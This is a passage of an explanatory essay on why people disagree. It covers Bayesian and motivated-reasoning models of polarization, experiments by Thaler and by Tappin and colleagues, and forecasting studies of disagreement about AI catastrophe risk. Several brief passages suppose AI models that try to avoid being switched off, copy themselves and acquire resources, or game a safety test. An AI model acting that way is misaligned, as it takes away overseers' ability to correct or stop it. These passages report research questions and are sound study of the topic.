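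If *p* is the probability that the system is dangerous, this report had a probability of ½ × *p* + ½ × (1 − *p*), or ½. The probability of getting both heads and this report was ½ × *p*. The probability of heads given the report is therefore *p*, which can be anything from 10% to 90%. Had the report been "safe", the probability of heads would have been 1 − *p*, which covers the same range. So whichever report she hears, her probability for heads goes from exactly 50% to a range of 10–90%, and she learns nothing about the system.

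This conflicts with the value of evidence. Suppose she has a ticket that pays £1 if the coin landed heads, and she judges bets by the lowest probability in her set. The ticket is worth 50p to her before the report and 10p after either report, so she would pay not to hear the report. Dorst objects that models of this kind either violate the value of evidence or behave like standard Bayesianism.

Two people who start with the same set of probabilities and hear the same report finish with the same, wider set, so dilation does not polarize people by itself. But if they must then each give a single probability, one may say 20% and the other 80%, and both answers are consistent with the set they share.

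People can also polarize in other models where they don't hold exact probabilities. In *On attitude polarization under Bayesian learning with non-additive beliefs*, the weights a person gives to a claim and its opposite need not add up to 100%. People's beliefs can then diverge even though they all see the same sample, however large, and in one version they diverge despite starting with the same prior. The paper presents this as learning with a psychological bias, not as an ideal, and its models reduce to ordinary Bayesian learning when there is no ambiguity.

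### When people dislike ambiguity

*Polarization and Ambiguity* (Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff, 2013) studies two people who agree on all the likelihoods, so under Bayes' rule their beliefs could not move in opposite directions. Each has an ordinary prior, but both are *ambiguity averse*, meaning they dislike plans whose expected result depends heavily on a fact they are unsure about.

Suppose Priya thinks there is an 80% chance that a system is dangerous. She has to give a forecast between 0% (safe) and 100% (dangerous), and her loss is the square of its distance from the truth. A forecast of 50% would give her the same loss whether the system was dangerous or safe, so the ambiguity wouldn't affect her loss at all. A higher forecast gives a smaller loss on average but a larger one if the system is safe. Suppose she balances these concerns by squaring her expected loss in each case and choosing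 the forecast that minimises the average of the squares, weighted by her probabilities. With no further information, she would forecast 61%.

Now suppose the system will be tested. A dangerous system has an 80% chance of a high reading, 10% of a medium one and 10% of a low one. A safe system has an 80% chance of a low reading, 10% of a medium one and 10% of a high one. By the economists' equations, Priya's best plan is to forecast 94% after a high reading, 66% after a medium one and 20% after a low one. She can go above 61% after a medium reading because a safe system would probably have given a low reading, and her forecast would then have been nearly right.

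The test reads medium, which is equally likely either way, so Bayes' rule would leave her at 80%. But the chance of a low reading no longer protects her, and at 80% she would now want to lower her forecast from the planned 66% to 61%. Baliga and colleagues assume that people update in whatever way keeps them willing to carry out their original plan, so her probability has to rise to 88%, where 66% is her best forecast. A colleague who is equally averse to ambiguity and starts at 20% moves to 12% for the same reason, so they disagree more after an uninformative result.

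Baliga and colleagues prove that this can't happen after the most extreme readings, such as high and low in this test. It does happen after a neutral reading if people's starting beliefs are opposed and extreme enough.

Ambiguity aversion, like a dislike of risk, is part of Priya's preferences, not her beliefs. Two people could agree on how bad every outcome is and still differ in how much they would give up for a plan that works tolerably whatever the truth is. Many people would call that a difference in values. But polarization in this model doesn't depend on such a difference, and Priya and her colleague have identical preferences. The results hold whether or not the two people are equally averse to ambiguity, as long as their initial beliefs differ.

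Their shared preferences do affect their beliefs. If neither minded ambiguity, both would follow Bayes' rule and their beliefs would not change. Priya's 88% also depends on how her forecasts are scored, which has nothing to do with the system. Baliga and colleagues defend this kind of updating by arguing that abandoning a plan leads to worse results by one's own earlier standards. That gives Priya a reason to stick to her forecast of 66%, but a much weaker reason to think that the system has become more likely to be dangerous.

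### Remembering an unclear signal as a clear one

*Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation* (Fryer, Harms and Jackson, 2019) describes a simpler way for people to polarize. Some signals in its model are unclear, but these are equally common whichever theory is true, so a rational person should ignore them. Since there is no doubt about what the unclear signals warrant, they are not ambiguous in Dorst's sense.

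Suppose either theory A or theory B is true. A clear signal points to the true theory two times out of three, and half of all signals are unclear. When a person receives an unclear signal, she decides that it favoured whichever theory she already thinks more likely. She then remembers the decision and forgets that the signal was unclear. Her prior therefore counts twice, first as her starting point and again through its effect on what she remembers as evidence.

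In the economists' example, two people start with probabilities of 75% and 25% for theory A, then see the same signals. The last column shows the probability an ideal Bayesian who started at 25% would reach.

| Signal | Starts at 75% | Starts at 25% | Ideal Bayesian from 25% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear, for A | 86% | 40% | 40% |
| Unclear | 92% | 25% | 40% |
| Unclear | 96% | 14% | 40% |
| Clear, for B | 92% | 8% | 25% |
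| Clear, for A | 96% | 14% | 40% |
| Unclear | 98% | 8% | 40% |
| Clear, for A | 99% | 14% | 57% |

Three of the four clear signals favoured A, and the ideal Bayesian now leans towards it. The person who started with the same prior has become more confident of B.

More evidence may never correct this. Fryer and colleagues show that if clear signals are right two times out of three and more than a quarter of all signals are unclear, two such people can become permanently certain of opposite theories. The probability of this approaches 100% as the share of unclear signals approaches 100%. An ideal Bayesian who saw the same signals would eventually learn the truth. The order of the signals also affects what such people conclude, though it would make no difference to an ideal Bayesian. If the evidence for B had come first, a person who leaned slightly towards A might have switched to B and interpreted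 every later unclear signal in its favour.

Fryer and colleagues call this bounded rationality. Guessing what an unclear signal meant is sensible if one has to act on it at once, and they prove that always guessing in line with one's current belief is close to optimal for someone who cares mostly about the near future. The mistake is to store the guess as if it were an observation. An ideal reasoner with unlimited memory would record the signal as unclear. In an earlier version of the paper, *Updating Beliefs with Ambiguous Evidence* (2013), Fryer, Harms and Jackson acknowledge that the method saves computation but "loses some information". A patient person with the same poor memory could do much better by interpreting unclear signals at random for a long time before starting to trust her beliefs.

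They also ran an online experiment with 608 people. Participants read six summaries of real research on whether the death penalty deters murder and six on whether human activity causes global warming. For each topic, two summaries were strongly in favour, two strongly against and two in between. People rated their belief before and after reading, and after each summary they rated which way it pointed. People whose initial beliefs were at opposite ends of the scale differed by 0.8 standard deviations in how they interpreted the same summary. More than half of the participants ended up further from the average belief on at least one topic.

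The second result is less striking than it sounds. If people's opinions had moved at random, with an even chance of moving away from the average on each topic, about three quarters of people would have moved away on at least one topic. Opinions about climate change did become significantly more spread out, but opinions about the death penalty did not. The first result fits the model, but it also fits a Bayesian who uses what she already believes to judge how reliable a study is, as Mei did with the institute. The design can't show whether participants forgot that a summary had been unclear. Fryer and colleagues say that no experiment can really reject Bayesian updating, because participants might have richer beliefs about the world that would make their answers rational.

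## Separating value-driven belief from different priors and likelihoods

Fryer and colleagues warn that participants' unstated beliefs can make almost any answer rational. If so, an observer of a real argument is in a worse position than an experimenter, because she usually knows only that the two sides still disagree. She can use this continued disagreement as evidence about its cause by comparing how likely it would be if values were behind the dispute with how likely it would be if they were not.

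### How much persistence shows

Suppose the observer starts with even odds that values drive a dispute about a probability. What people want has no place in Bayes' rule, so this means that wishes are pulling at least one side's beliefs. She thinks such a dispute has a 95% chance of surviving a long exchange of evidence. Her conclusion then depends on how often other disputes survive:

| Chance of persistence if values are not the cause | Likelihood ratio of persistence | Probability that values are the cause, if the dispute persists | The same, if the parties come to agree |
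| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 9.5 | 90% | 5% |
| 80% | 1.2 | 54% | 20% |

These numbers are invented, but inferring different values from lasting disagreement requires numbers like those in the first row. An observer who uses 10% believes that unmotivated people who exchange their evidence nearly always come to agree. But incomplete sharing, different priors, different likelihoods, hidden third variables and ambiguous evidence can each keep a dispute going. If each independently had a 28% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one did would be 81%.

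Persistence is still some evidence that values are the cause, since it raises the probability from 50% to 54%. The strength of that evidence depends on how often honest disagreement would last as long, which varies with the question. If two people still disagree about their shares of a restaurant bill after an hour with a calculator, it is reasonable to suspect that one of them doesn't want to pay, because honest disagreement would probably last that long less than 10% of the time. For a catastrophe that can happen only once, debated for a few weeks, the 80% estimate may be too low. At 97%, persistence would be very slight evidence *against* values as the cause.

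A ten-year dispute is only slightly stronger evidence of value-driven belief than a one-year dispute. If different priors kept two people disagreeing in the first year, they will probably do so in the second as well.

### Wishes that look like evidence

The observer may not be able to tell whether people's values affected their beliefs, even with their probabilities from before and after they saw some evidence. Suppose Laura and Simon both give a claim a probability of 20%, read the same report, and then give it 60%. Laura thinks the report has a likelihood ratio of 2, which should take her odds from 1:4 to 2:4, or 33%. But she wants the claim to be true, and her wish triples her odds to 6:4, or 60%. Simon doesn't care whether the claim is true, but he thinks the report has a likelihood ratio of 6, which also takes his odds from 1:4 to 6:4.

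If *k* is the factor by which a person's wishes multiply her odds, then

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio × *k*

For Simon, *k* is 1. Someone who knows only the two probabilities can work out the product of the last two terms, which is 6 for both people, but not the value of each term. Movement in the "wrong" direction doesn't reveal motivation either. If Laura had wanted the claim to be false, with a *k* of 1/4, she would have fallen from 20% to 11%. An unmotivated reader would also have fallen if they thought the report counted against the claim, as Felix thought a pass did when the safety test could be gamed.

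*Information Theory and Biased Beliefs* (Little, 2022) derives the factor *k* from a model of a person who wants to be accurate but also enjoys believing some things more than others. She incurs a penalty for moving away from the unbiased probabilities and gets an amount of pleasure *v* from believing each possibility. Her best compromise is to multiply the unbiased probability of each possibility by e^*v* and rescale the results to add up to 100%. Bayes' rule does the same with likelihoods. With two possibilities, *k* is e raised to the difference between the two pleasures, so Laura's factor of 3 corresponds to a difference of about 1.1.

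An observer can also mistake the effect of a wish for a prior. Suppose Laura's unbiased odds are 1:12, but her wish has already tripled them to 1:4 when the observer first asks. The report doubles her unbiased odds to 1:6, and her wish triples those to 1:2. She has gone from 20% to 33%, as a Bayesian with a likelihood ratio of 2 should. Even an observer who knew how strong she thought the report was would find nothing wrong with her update.

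Little's earlier paper, *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, shows more generally that anyone with motives of this kind has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", an unmotivated person who would hold the same beliefs after any signal. Researchers therefore can't detect motivated reasoning by comparing how people from different parties or with different priors respond to information, even if they follow the same people over time or ask about several questions at once.

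The result also does little to defend the people in a dispute. That a Bayesian could have reached the same pattern of opinions is no real evidence that their wishes didn't influence them. Jern and colleagues showed that the students who polarized over capital punishment could have been reasoning well, but those students may still have believed what they wanted to believe.

### Partisans and climate sceptics

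In 2009 Bullock examined the formal models and found that Bayesians need not agree more as they learn. Many political scientists studying how well voters think had assumed that they must, and so that partisans who fail to do so must be biased. Bullock concluded that disagreement among partisans is never clear evidence of bias. He doesn't think most partisans are Bayesians, but he finds their reactions to new information surprisingly close to what Bayes' rule would recommend.

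Bullock (2007), a dissertation chapter, argues that the most widely used Bayesian model of political learning rules out polarization and enduring disagreement, but that other Bayesian models allow them. It concludes that Bayes' theorem is inadequate as a standard of rationality because it is compatible with so many ways of thinking. That is right if the critic may choose the priors and likelihoods after seeing how people responded, but the standard is much more demanding if people have to state them beforehand.

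A climate sceptic might dismiss a scientific report on warming and accept a newspaper article that calls warming a hoax. She may be protecting her opinion, or she may want to be accurate but distrust scientists and trust the newspaper. She ends up with the same belief either way, so her belief alone doesn't show which explanation is right. Druckman and McGrath (2018) call this the observational equivalence problem in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*.

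Druckman and McGrath discuss a study which found that between 2010 and 2014, support for action on climate change rose among Democrats and fell among Republicans. The researchers took this as strong evidence of motivated reasoning. Druckman and McGrath reply that the two groups may have heard different things or trusted different politicians, and that politicians' positions were diverging at the time.

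The same ambiguity appears in an experiment that seems much harder to explain without motives. Republicans each read one of eight messages in favour of government action on climate change. None increased their support, and three reduced it. The readers may have thought up counterarguments to defend their position. But a reader who believes that a message is meant for people with opposite interests can also sensibly treat it as a reason to do the reverse.

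The distinction matters for persuading the sceptic. If she is defending a conclusion, better evidence won't help until she has less reason to defend it, but someone she trusts might convince her with the same facts if her objection is to the source.

A third possibility is that the sceptic doesn't believe what she tells the interviewer. Druckman and McGrath point out that people sometimes answer a factual question to show which side they support. Her wishes would then affect her answer but not her belief. They say there is little clear evidence that motivated reasoning is either common or rare, and they wonder whether they went looking for ambiguous evidence themselves.

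### News about one's own guess

A researcher can avoid this problem by giving people a message whose likelihood ratio has to be 1. Priors and likelihoods then can't explain any change in belief, which leaves only *k*. Thaler (2022), in *The Fake News Effect*, found a way to do this for almost any question with a numerical answer.

One of his questions gave the American murder and manslaughter rate in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, as 54 per million, and asked for the rate in 2016. Participants gave their median, the number they thought the answer was equally likely to be above or below. They then read a message that the answer was greater or less than their median. The message came at random from "True News", which was always right, or "Fake News", which was always wrong. Participants estimated the probability that it came from True News.

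Suppose a Republican's median guess is 60, and she reads that the answer is greater. True News would send that message if the answer were above 60, and Fake News would send it if the answer were below 60. She thinks each is 50% likely, so she learns nothing about the source from the message. A Democrat who guesses 50 also learns nothing about the source, however much the two disagree about crime, because her message refers to her own guess.

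Thaler assumed that Republicans would rather believe that crime rose under Obama and Democrats that it fell. If wishes affect judgement, Republicans should trust the message "greater" more than the message "less". People who generally overreact or underreact to evidence would not show this pattern, because there is no evidence here to react to.

He ran the experiment online in June 2018. Of the 987 Americans who passed his checks, 897 preferred one party to the other. On nine political topics, they rated messages that suited their party as 9 percentage points more likely to be true, on average, than messages that didn't. The difference was significant for eight of the nine topics and larger among stronger partisans. Their trust in messages about neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between. A preregistered replication with new participants a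 year later confirmed the main results.

Participants also trusted Fake News more than True News, by 6 points. This would follow if their wishes had already affected their guesses. For example, the correct murder rate was 53, so a Republican who guessed 60 would hear "less" from True News and "greater", which suited her party, from Fake News. When participants had the chance to guess again, they were more likely to follow a message that took them away from the average guess than one that took them towards it, so they polarized even though the messages contained no information for a Bayesian.

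The effect is precisely measured but small. In this experiment, trusting a message means believing that the answer lies on the side it names. A 9-point gap therefore means participants gave a probability of about 54.5%, averaged over the two kinds of message, to the side that suited their party, just after saying the two sides were equally likely. That corresponds to a *k* of about 1.2. Two people with opposite wishes of this strength would differ in their odds by a factor of about 1.4, whereas Paula and Oscar differ by a factor of 250. About fifteen effects of this size would produce a factor of 250 if none wore off, but the experiment doesn't show whether they accumulate.

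### What Thaler has to assume

The argument works only if the first guess is the participant's median. Suppose a Republican writes 60 in a hurry, although with more thought she would have said 65. "Greater" is then more likely to be true than "less", and she is right to trust it more. Random errors of this kind would not produce Thaler's result, because they would make some guesses too high and others too low, but errors that systematically leaned away from people's own party would. People might move towards their party's view when they see the question again and think about it more. Thaler found that participants spent about the same time on welcome and unwelcome messages (14.6 and 14.8 seconds), which counts against the idea that they thought harder about welcome news but doesn't rule out every version of the explanation.

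Some participants may have answered to support their party instead of reporting their beliefs, but accurate answers raised their chance of a $10 bonus, which gave them a reason to answer truthfully. Participants also moved further in the same direction after their first guess. Thaler argues that someone who was only supporting their party would have had no reason to do this, because they would already have shown that support in their first guess.

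The experiment also requires the researcher to know what people want to be true. That is fairly easy with political parties, but harder with AI risk. A pessimist may hope to be wrong because they dread a catastrophe, but may also want to be right because their reputation depends on it. If half of the pessimists wanted to be right and half wanted to be wrong, their average *k* would be 1 even if every one of them engaged in motivated reasoning.

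Wanting a belief to be true is also different from wanting a particular outcome for the world. Thaler thinks his participants favoured beliefs that supported their political identity, whether or not those beliefs were optimistic. A Republican can like hearing that murders rose under Obama without wanting more murders. She and a Democrat may want the same murder rate, just as Kahan's barber may want the same climate as everyone else.

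Thaler's questions were about American politics and the participants' own performance, not AI. Adapting the method to AI risk would require a question with a known answer, so that a message could be certain to be true. Nobody knows the probability of catastrophe, but a researcher could ask in how many of 100 test runs a certain model tried to avoid being switched off. If pessimists trusted the message "greater" more and optimists trusted "less" more, their wishes would be affecting how they judge news about AI. It would still be unclear how much of their disagreement about catastrophe came from those wishes.

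### Comparing people with a Bayesian benchmark

Researchers can also use informative evidence if they measure each person's prior and likelihoods, then use Bayes' rule to calculate the posterior that person should reach. *Bayesian or biased?* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) adapted this method from *Learning Together Slowly* (Hill, 2017).

In their first study, 501 Americans estimated the probability that each of 16 political statements was true. Eight statements favoured each party, and eight of the 16 were true. After each answer, participants saw the word "TRUE" or "FALSE", knowing that this signal was right two times out of three. Later they rated the statements again. A participant who started at 60% and saw "TRUE" should have doubled her odds and moved to 75%, so moving to 80% would have been 5 points too far. Someone who is merely cautious updates too little whichever party a signal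 favours, while a politically biased person updates more after welcome signals than after unwelcome ones.

Tappin and colleagues wanted to test a popular explanation for results like Kahan's, in which the gap over climate change was widest among the most numerate people. The explanation is that clever people are better at distorting evidence to suit their politics. Earlier experiments that supported it had asked people to rate evidence that made their side look good or bad. But evidence that makes a person's side look bad usually also conflicts with her specific beliefs about the issue, and she may rate it poorly for that reason alone.

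Ratings can also be a bad guide to changes of belief. In a 1987 experiment that Tappin and colleagues describe, women who drank a lot of coffee were more critical than other people of research linking heavy coffee drinking to a disease in women, but they still became considerably more worried about getting the disease.

Participants who did well on a test of analytic thinking, which used questions with a tempting wrong answer, came closer to the Bayesian benchmark. Compared with low scorers, they gave more weight to welcome signals relative to unwelcome ones, but mainly because low scorers gave too much weight to unwelcome signals. Overall, participants showed little sign of political bias.

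In a second study, with 1,004 people, the researchers no longer told participants how reliable the signals were. Instead, they calculated each person's benchmark from that person's own estimate of the reliability. Participants now changed their beliefs much less than their estimates required, but the high scorers again came closest to their benchmarks, and they treated welcome and unwelcome signals almost alike.

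The second study allows for differences in likelihoods, but it could miss cases where a wish influenced them. If Laura puts her report's likelihood ratio at 6 because she wants the claim to be true, a benchmark based on her own estimate will be 60%, and her belief will match it exactly. Participants judged how reliable the signals were in general, which made this less likely than if they had judged each signal separately. The first study avoided the problem by telling participants the reliability, provided they believed it. In both studies, wishes could have shaped the priors without affecting the comparison.

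These results don't contradict Thaler's. A factor of 1.2 is easy to miss when people also make larger, unmotivated mistakes with informative signals, which is why Thaler used uninformative ones. Tappin and colleagues were also mainly asking whether bias grows with analytic thinking. They add that their statements, though partisan, were less heated than issues such as gun control, so a more divisive topic might have produced more bias. None of their statements was about the danger of AI.

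### Changing what people want

Merola says in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that most scholars now accept that a successful test has to manipulate people's motives, and argues that nobody had yet done this cleanly. If an experiment randomly assigns people one of two motives, the two groups will have the same priors and likelihoods on average. Any later difference between them must come from the motive or from something else the manipulation changed.

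Little mentions experiments that randomly assigned people to sides in a legal negotiation or a debating tournament. Participants came to report beliefs that suited their side, even when they had a financial incentive to be accurate. This is better evidence of motivated reasoning than any comparison of Democrats with Republicans. But a debater also looks for arguments on her side, so she may finish with different evidence from her opponent, as in Dorst's simulation of people who hear only one side.

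Druckman and McGrath report another experiment, in which everyone read the same facts about an American energy law. Some participants also learned that Democrats had endorsed it, or that Republicans had. Those who expected to have to justify their opinion of the law ignored the endorsements. Those without such a prompt supported the law if their own party endorsed it and opposed it if the other party did. This suggests that people's goals affect how they use information. However, the experiment measured support for a policy, which can depend on values without any distortion of belief. Also, the researchers asked other participants to justify their party loyalty, and they may simply have taken this as an invitation to express support for their party.

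Asking people what they believe may not be enough if, as Rigoli (2026) proposes in *Bayes or Pascal?*, they unconsciously calculate a Bayesian posterior and then adopt whichever belief has the highest expected value. Suppose a person's posterior that the climate is changing dramatically is 20%. Believing this is worth 10 to her if it is true and 2 if it is false, so the belief has an expected value of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6. If believing that climate change is a hoax has an expected value of 2, she will sincerely believe in climate change despite her 20% posterior.

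In this model, a conscious belief works like a verdict whose threshold depends on how bad each possible error would be. People who want different things could therefore have the same priors and likelihoods and still believe different things. Rigoli offers no new test of this theory. He finds the evidence for motivated reasoning compelling but acknowledges that the debate is "far from settled".

### Priors that express values

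A person's prior might itself come from her values, in which case priors and wishes are not rival explanations. Vassend (2017), in *Goals and the Informativeness of Prior Probabilities*, argues that how informative a piece of evidence is to a Bayesian depends on whether she wants to learn the truth or choose the best action, and shows how to derive priors that depend on the goal. Suppose a regulator gives danger a high prior because missing it would be terrible, while an engineer chooses a prior only for its accuracy. Both then update perfectly and still disagree. Their disagreement could fairly be called value-driven, so showing that two people have different priors doesn't rule out values as the cause.

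A difference in priors doesn't establish a difference in values, since priors can also come from temperament or experience. An observer would need further evidence to show that values set the priors. The observer could ask a regulator who gives an accident a 20% probability to imagine that it were just as likely but would do little harm, and then to state its probability again. If her answer fell to 5%, the 20% was not purely a forecast. If she then also acted at a low threshold because the accident would be terrible, she would be mistakenly counting the same harm twice.

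Asking people which premises they reject, as some analyses of AI debates do, can narrow down where they differ. But people can accept or reject a premise because of what they want to be true, as easily as they can a conclusion, so we still have to ask whether their disagreement about the premise comes from their values or from different priors and likelihoods.

### What agreement would show

When disputes that aren't driven by values usually last, reaching agreement is stronger evidence about a dispute's cause than continuing to disagree. If 80% of such disputes last, agreement lowers the probability that values are the cause from 50% to 20%, while continued disagreement barely raises it.

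People who come to agree about a probability may still want different things. Two generals on opposite sides can agree that an attack has a 70% chance of success, even though only one of them wants it to succeed.

Agreement also doesn't show that wishes had no effect. Suppose two people would both have odds of 1:1 without bias, but wishes triple one person's odds and divide the other's by 3, so that they start at 75% and 25%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 takes them to 99.97% and 99.7%. Their wishes still change their odds by the same factors, but the evidence is strong enough that they now nearly agree. Thaler likewise expects motivated people to become less polarized if they receive precise information.

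People can also agree because they want the same thing to be true. If two investors in an AI company both give its new model a 1% chance of being dangerous, their agreement is poor evidence that either has judged the model fairly.

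## What studies of disagreement about AI risk have found

Researchers who study disagreement about AI risk have mostly looked for where the two sides' reasoning diverges, rather than testing whether people believe what they want to. Many of the differences they have found resemble the different priors, different likelihoods and hidden variables that can keep Bayesians with the same values from agreeing.

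### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) gives the full results of an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the collaboration in April and May 2023. A journal version of the paper followed in December 2025.

The project grew out of a 2022 forecasting tournament. Its AI experts gave a median probability of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Its superforecasters, who had exceptional records of predicting events a year or two ahead, gave a median of 0.38%. Months of discussion hardly changed either group's forecasts. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never absorbed the arguments for worrying, while others suspected that the experts spent too much time with people who agreed with them.

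Rosenberg and colleagues designed the new project partly to test these suspicions. The 11 pessimists were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, had recommended or approved them. The 11 optimists were nine superforecasters and two experts who had given extinction a probability below 1% in the tournament and had argued their case well. (Rosenberg and colleagues call the groups "concerned" and "skeptic", though many of the optimists said that AI worried them too.)

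Participants forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year, or the population below a million, for at least a million years. They then argued on a private forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for evidence that might change their minds. The median pessimist spent 31 hours on the project and the median optimist 80.

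| Probability of existential catastrophe | Pessimists | Optimists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| Median at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Mean at the start | 28.4% | 0.54% |
| Mean at the end | 23.8% | 0.46% |
| Range at the end | 2.4% to 55% | 0.0001% to 2% |

Going by group medians, the pessimists' odds of catastrophe were about 333 times the optimists' at the start (1:3 against 1:999) and about 208 times at the end. Shared evidence and shared likelihoods would have kept that ratio constant. The fall is only weak evidence that the two sides learned from each other, because the person in the middle of a group can change from one forecast to the next. With means instead of medians, the ratio falls only from about 73 to about 68, and the optimists' probability goes down instead of up.

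The participants' explanations also suggest that persuasion caused little of the change in their forecasts. Six pessimists lowered their forecasts and none raised them. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and three of the six said they were reassured by how seriously governments and the public had begun to take the risk. Only one mentioned something that sounds like part of the debate, the rate at which other species died out after humans appeared. Among the optimists, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

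### What each side knew of the other's case

Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that misunderstanding was the main cause of the disagreement. When the project ended, they asked participants for the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups' answers mostly matched. Both groups wrote, for example, that killing every human would be very hard and that the case for danger rests mainly on theory.

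When the optimists summarised the pessimists' case, they left out an argument the pessimists had listed themselves, which was that humanity will survive only if many things all go right. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary pointed this out.

Someone who can list an opponent's arguments may still lack the years of experience behind them, and even 80 hours is only two weeks of full-time work. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that a deeper kind of understanding may take longer to reach.

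Many AI researchers have had little exposure to the arguments about AI risk. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about two thirds of them academics. The survey found that 63% of the respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as protecting themselves.

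People who knew the term better were less likely to say that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. The difference was larger on whether "we can always just turn off" an AI that behaves badly. Only 15% of those who knew a fair amount about "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people) agreed, compared with 41% of the rest.

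Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research. But worry about AI could easily be what leads people to read the research in the first place. About 9% of the respondents were safety researchers, who would naturally know the terms and also worry about AI. Only about 10% of recipients replied to Field's emails, and those interested in safety may have been more likely to reply.

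Field also randomly assigned each participant one of four short readings: three warnings about powerful technology and a news article that did not mention existential risk. None had a clear effect on opinions. One reading is a weak test, but the optimists in the 2023 project read far more, could state the pessimists' main arguments, and still ended with estimates of 2% or below. Unfamiliarity with the arguments may explain why some AI researchers are unworried, but it doesn't explain much of the gap between people who have studied the question together.

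### Different starting assumptions

The optimists in the 2023 project tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes human extinction within a century look very unlikely. The pessimists started from what happened when a more intelligent species arrived. Large mammals died out on most continents as humans spread across them. That precedent is alarming if AI becomes much more capable than people.

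Both are reasonable ways to choose a prior, and a person can prefer either one without wanting a particular outcome. Experience may influence the choice. Superforecasters built their records on questions that mostly resolve within two years, and the world usually changes slowly over that period. Nobody yet knows how well their habits work for forecasts eighty years ahead.

The groups also gave different weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. Optimists said that extinction would require a long series of uncertain events, and some pessimists said the same about survival. Suppose both sides accept that five steps are required and that each has a 50% chance if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all five is about 3%. An optimist who thinks extinction requires the five steps will put its probability at about 3%, while a pessimist who thinks survival requires them will put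 the probability of extinction at about 97%. They can agree on how uncertain each step is and still disagree about which outcome follows if a step fails.

Distrust of long arguments also affects likelihoods. If clever people can construct a persuasive argument for almost any claim about the future, then hearing one is nearly as likely when the claim is false as when it is true. The argument's likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and a listener can follow and admire the reasoning without changing her forecast. The optimists were more willing to update on demonstrations, such as a real model showing dangerous abilities.

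Readers of the Institute's summary questioned whether this difference is one of general outlook. One pointed out that it would be special pleading if the pessimists trusted long arguments about AI but not about other subjects. Another suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, so the long arguments may result from the pessimists' position instead of causing it. Rosenberg and colleagues say they would like to find out whether the same people differ this way in other debates.

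### Evidence that would change their minds

Participants and staff suggested about 250 questions whose answers might change someone's forecast. Participants then forecast more than 30 of them, nearly all due to be settled by 2030, giving the probability that each event would happen and the probability of an existential catastrophe if it did. Dividing a person's odds of catastrophe if the event happens by their present odds gives their likelihood ratio for that event.

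One question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Here are the answers of a pessimist and an optimist to whom Rosenberg and colleagues gave the names Riley and Flint:

| | Riley | Flint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Present probability of catastrophe | 30% | 1.1% |
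| Probability that testers report these abilities | 55% | 1% |
| Probability of catastrophe if they do | 35% | 1.3% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.3 | 1.2 |

Riley and Flint would respond to the news in almost the same way, but Riley's odds would be about 40 times Flint's both before and after it. The gap between their probabilities would grow from 29 to 34 percentage points.

Riley and Flint nevertheless assign such a report very different likelihoods. Their answers imply that Riley gives it a 64% chance if a catastrophe is coming and a 51% chance if it isn't, while Flint gives it about 1.2% and 1.0%. Because Flint's two figures are so close, the report could astonish Flint and still hardly change Flint's forecast of catastrophe.

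This was still the most promising question for reducing disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues compared every pessimist with every optimist and ranked the pairs by how much the answer should bring them together. For the median pair, they expected it to reduce the disagreement by about one percentage point out of 23. Most of that reduction would come from pessimists worrying less if the testers did not report these abilities.

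These effects are so small partly because a Bayesian can't expect her own probability to rise on average. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to later putting it at 1% or above, so an optimist who expects to stay optimistic isn't necessarily being stubborn.

On other questions, people differed more in how they would interpret the same news. One question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, would halve their estimates of the risk by 2030. If they did, Riley's forecast would fall from 30% to 15%, a likelihood ratio of about 0.4. Seven of the nine optimists who answered would not change their forecasts at all. One of them, under the name Gus, explained that the researchers "seem to think very differently to me".

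The optimists' most informative question was whether superforecasters would become more worried. So each group would learn most from seeing people like themselves change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people expect that those whose reasoning they trust will change their minds only for good reasons. That is sensible, just as it was sensible for Mei and Jonas to judge the institute by what they already believed. But people who mainly trust those who agree with them will be slow to discover a mistake they share.

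Participants even disagreed about whether some evidence indicated a higher or lower risk. If the world economy grew by more than 15% in a year before 2070, ten of the 22 would think a catastrophe more likely, eight would think it less likely, and four would not change their minds. Some argued that such growth would mean people had learned to control very powerful AI. Others thought it would be a sign that AI powerful enough to be dangerous had arrived.

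The same growth is evidence about how powerful AI is and about how well people can control it, much as Nina and Felix learned something about the safety test as well as the model when the model passed. Both groups split over the growth. Six of the 11 pessimists would worry less, and five of the 11 optimists would worry more. If people were only defending their side, we might expect one group to find the growth reassuring and the other to find it alarming.

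### Near-agreement over a thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider range of bad outcomes from AI over a much longer period. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a scale of 10. The median pessimist gave a 40% probability to at least one of these happening within a thousand years, and the median optimist gave 30%.

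The question differs from the original one in two ways, since it covers more outcomes as well as more time. The groups' answers to other questions help to separate the two changes:

| Outcome | Pessimists' median | Optimists' median | Ratio of odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
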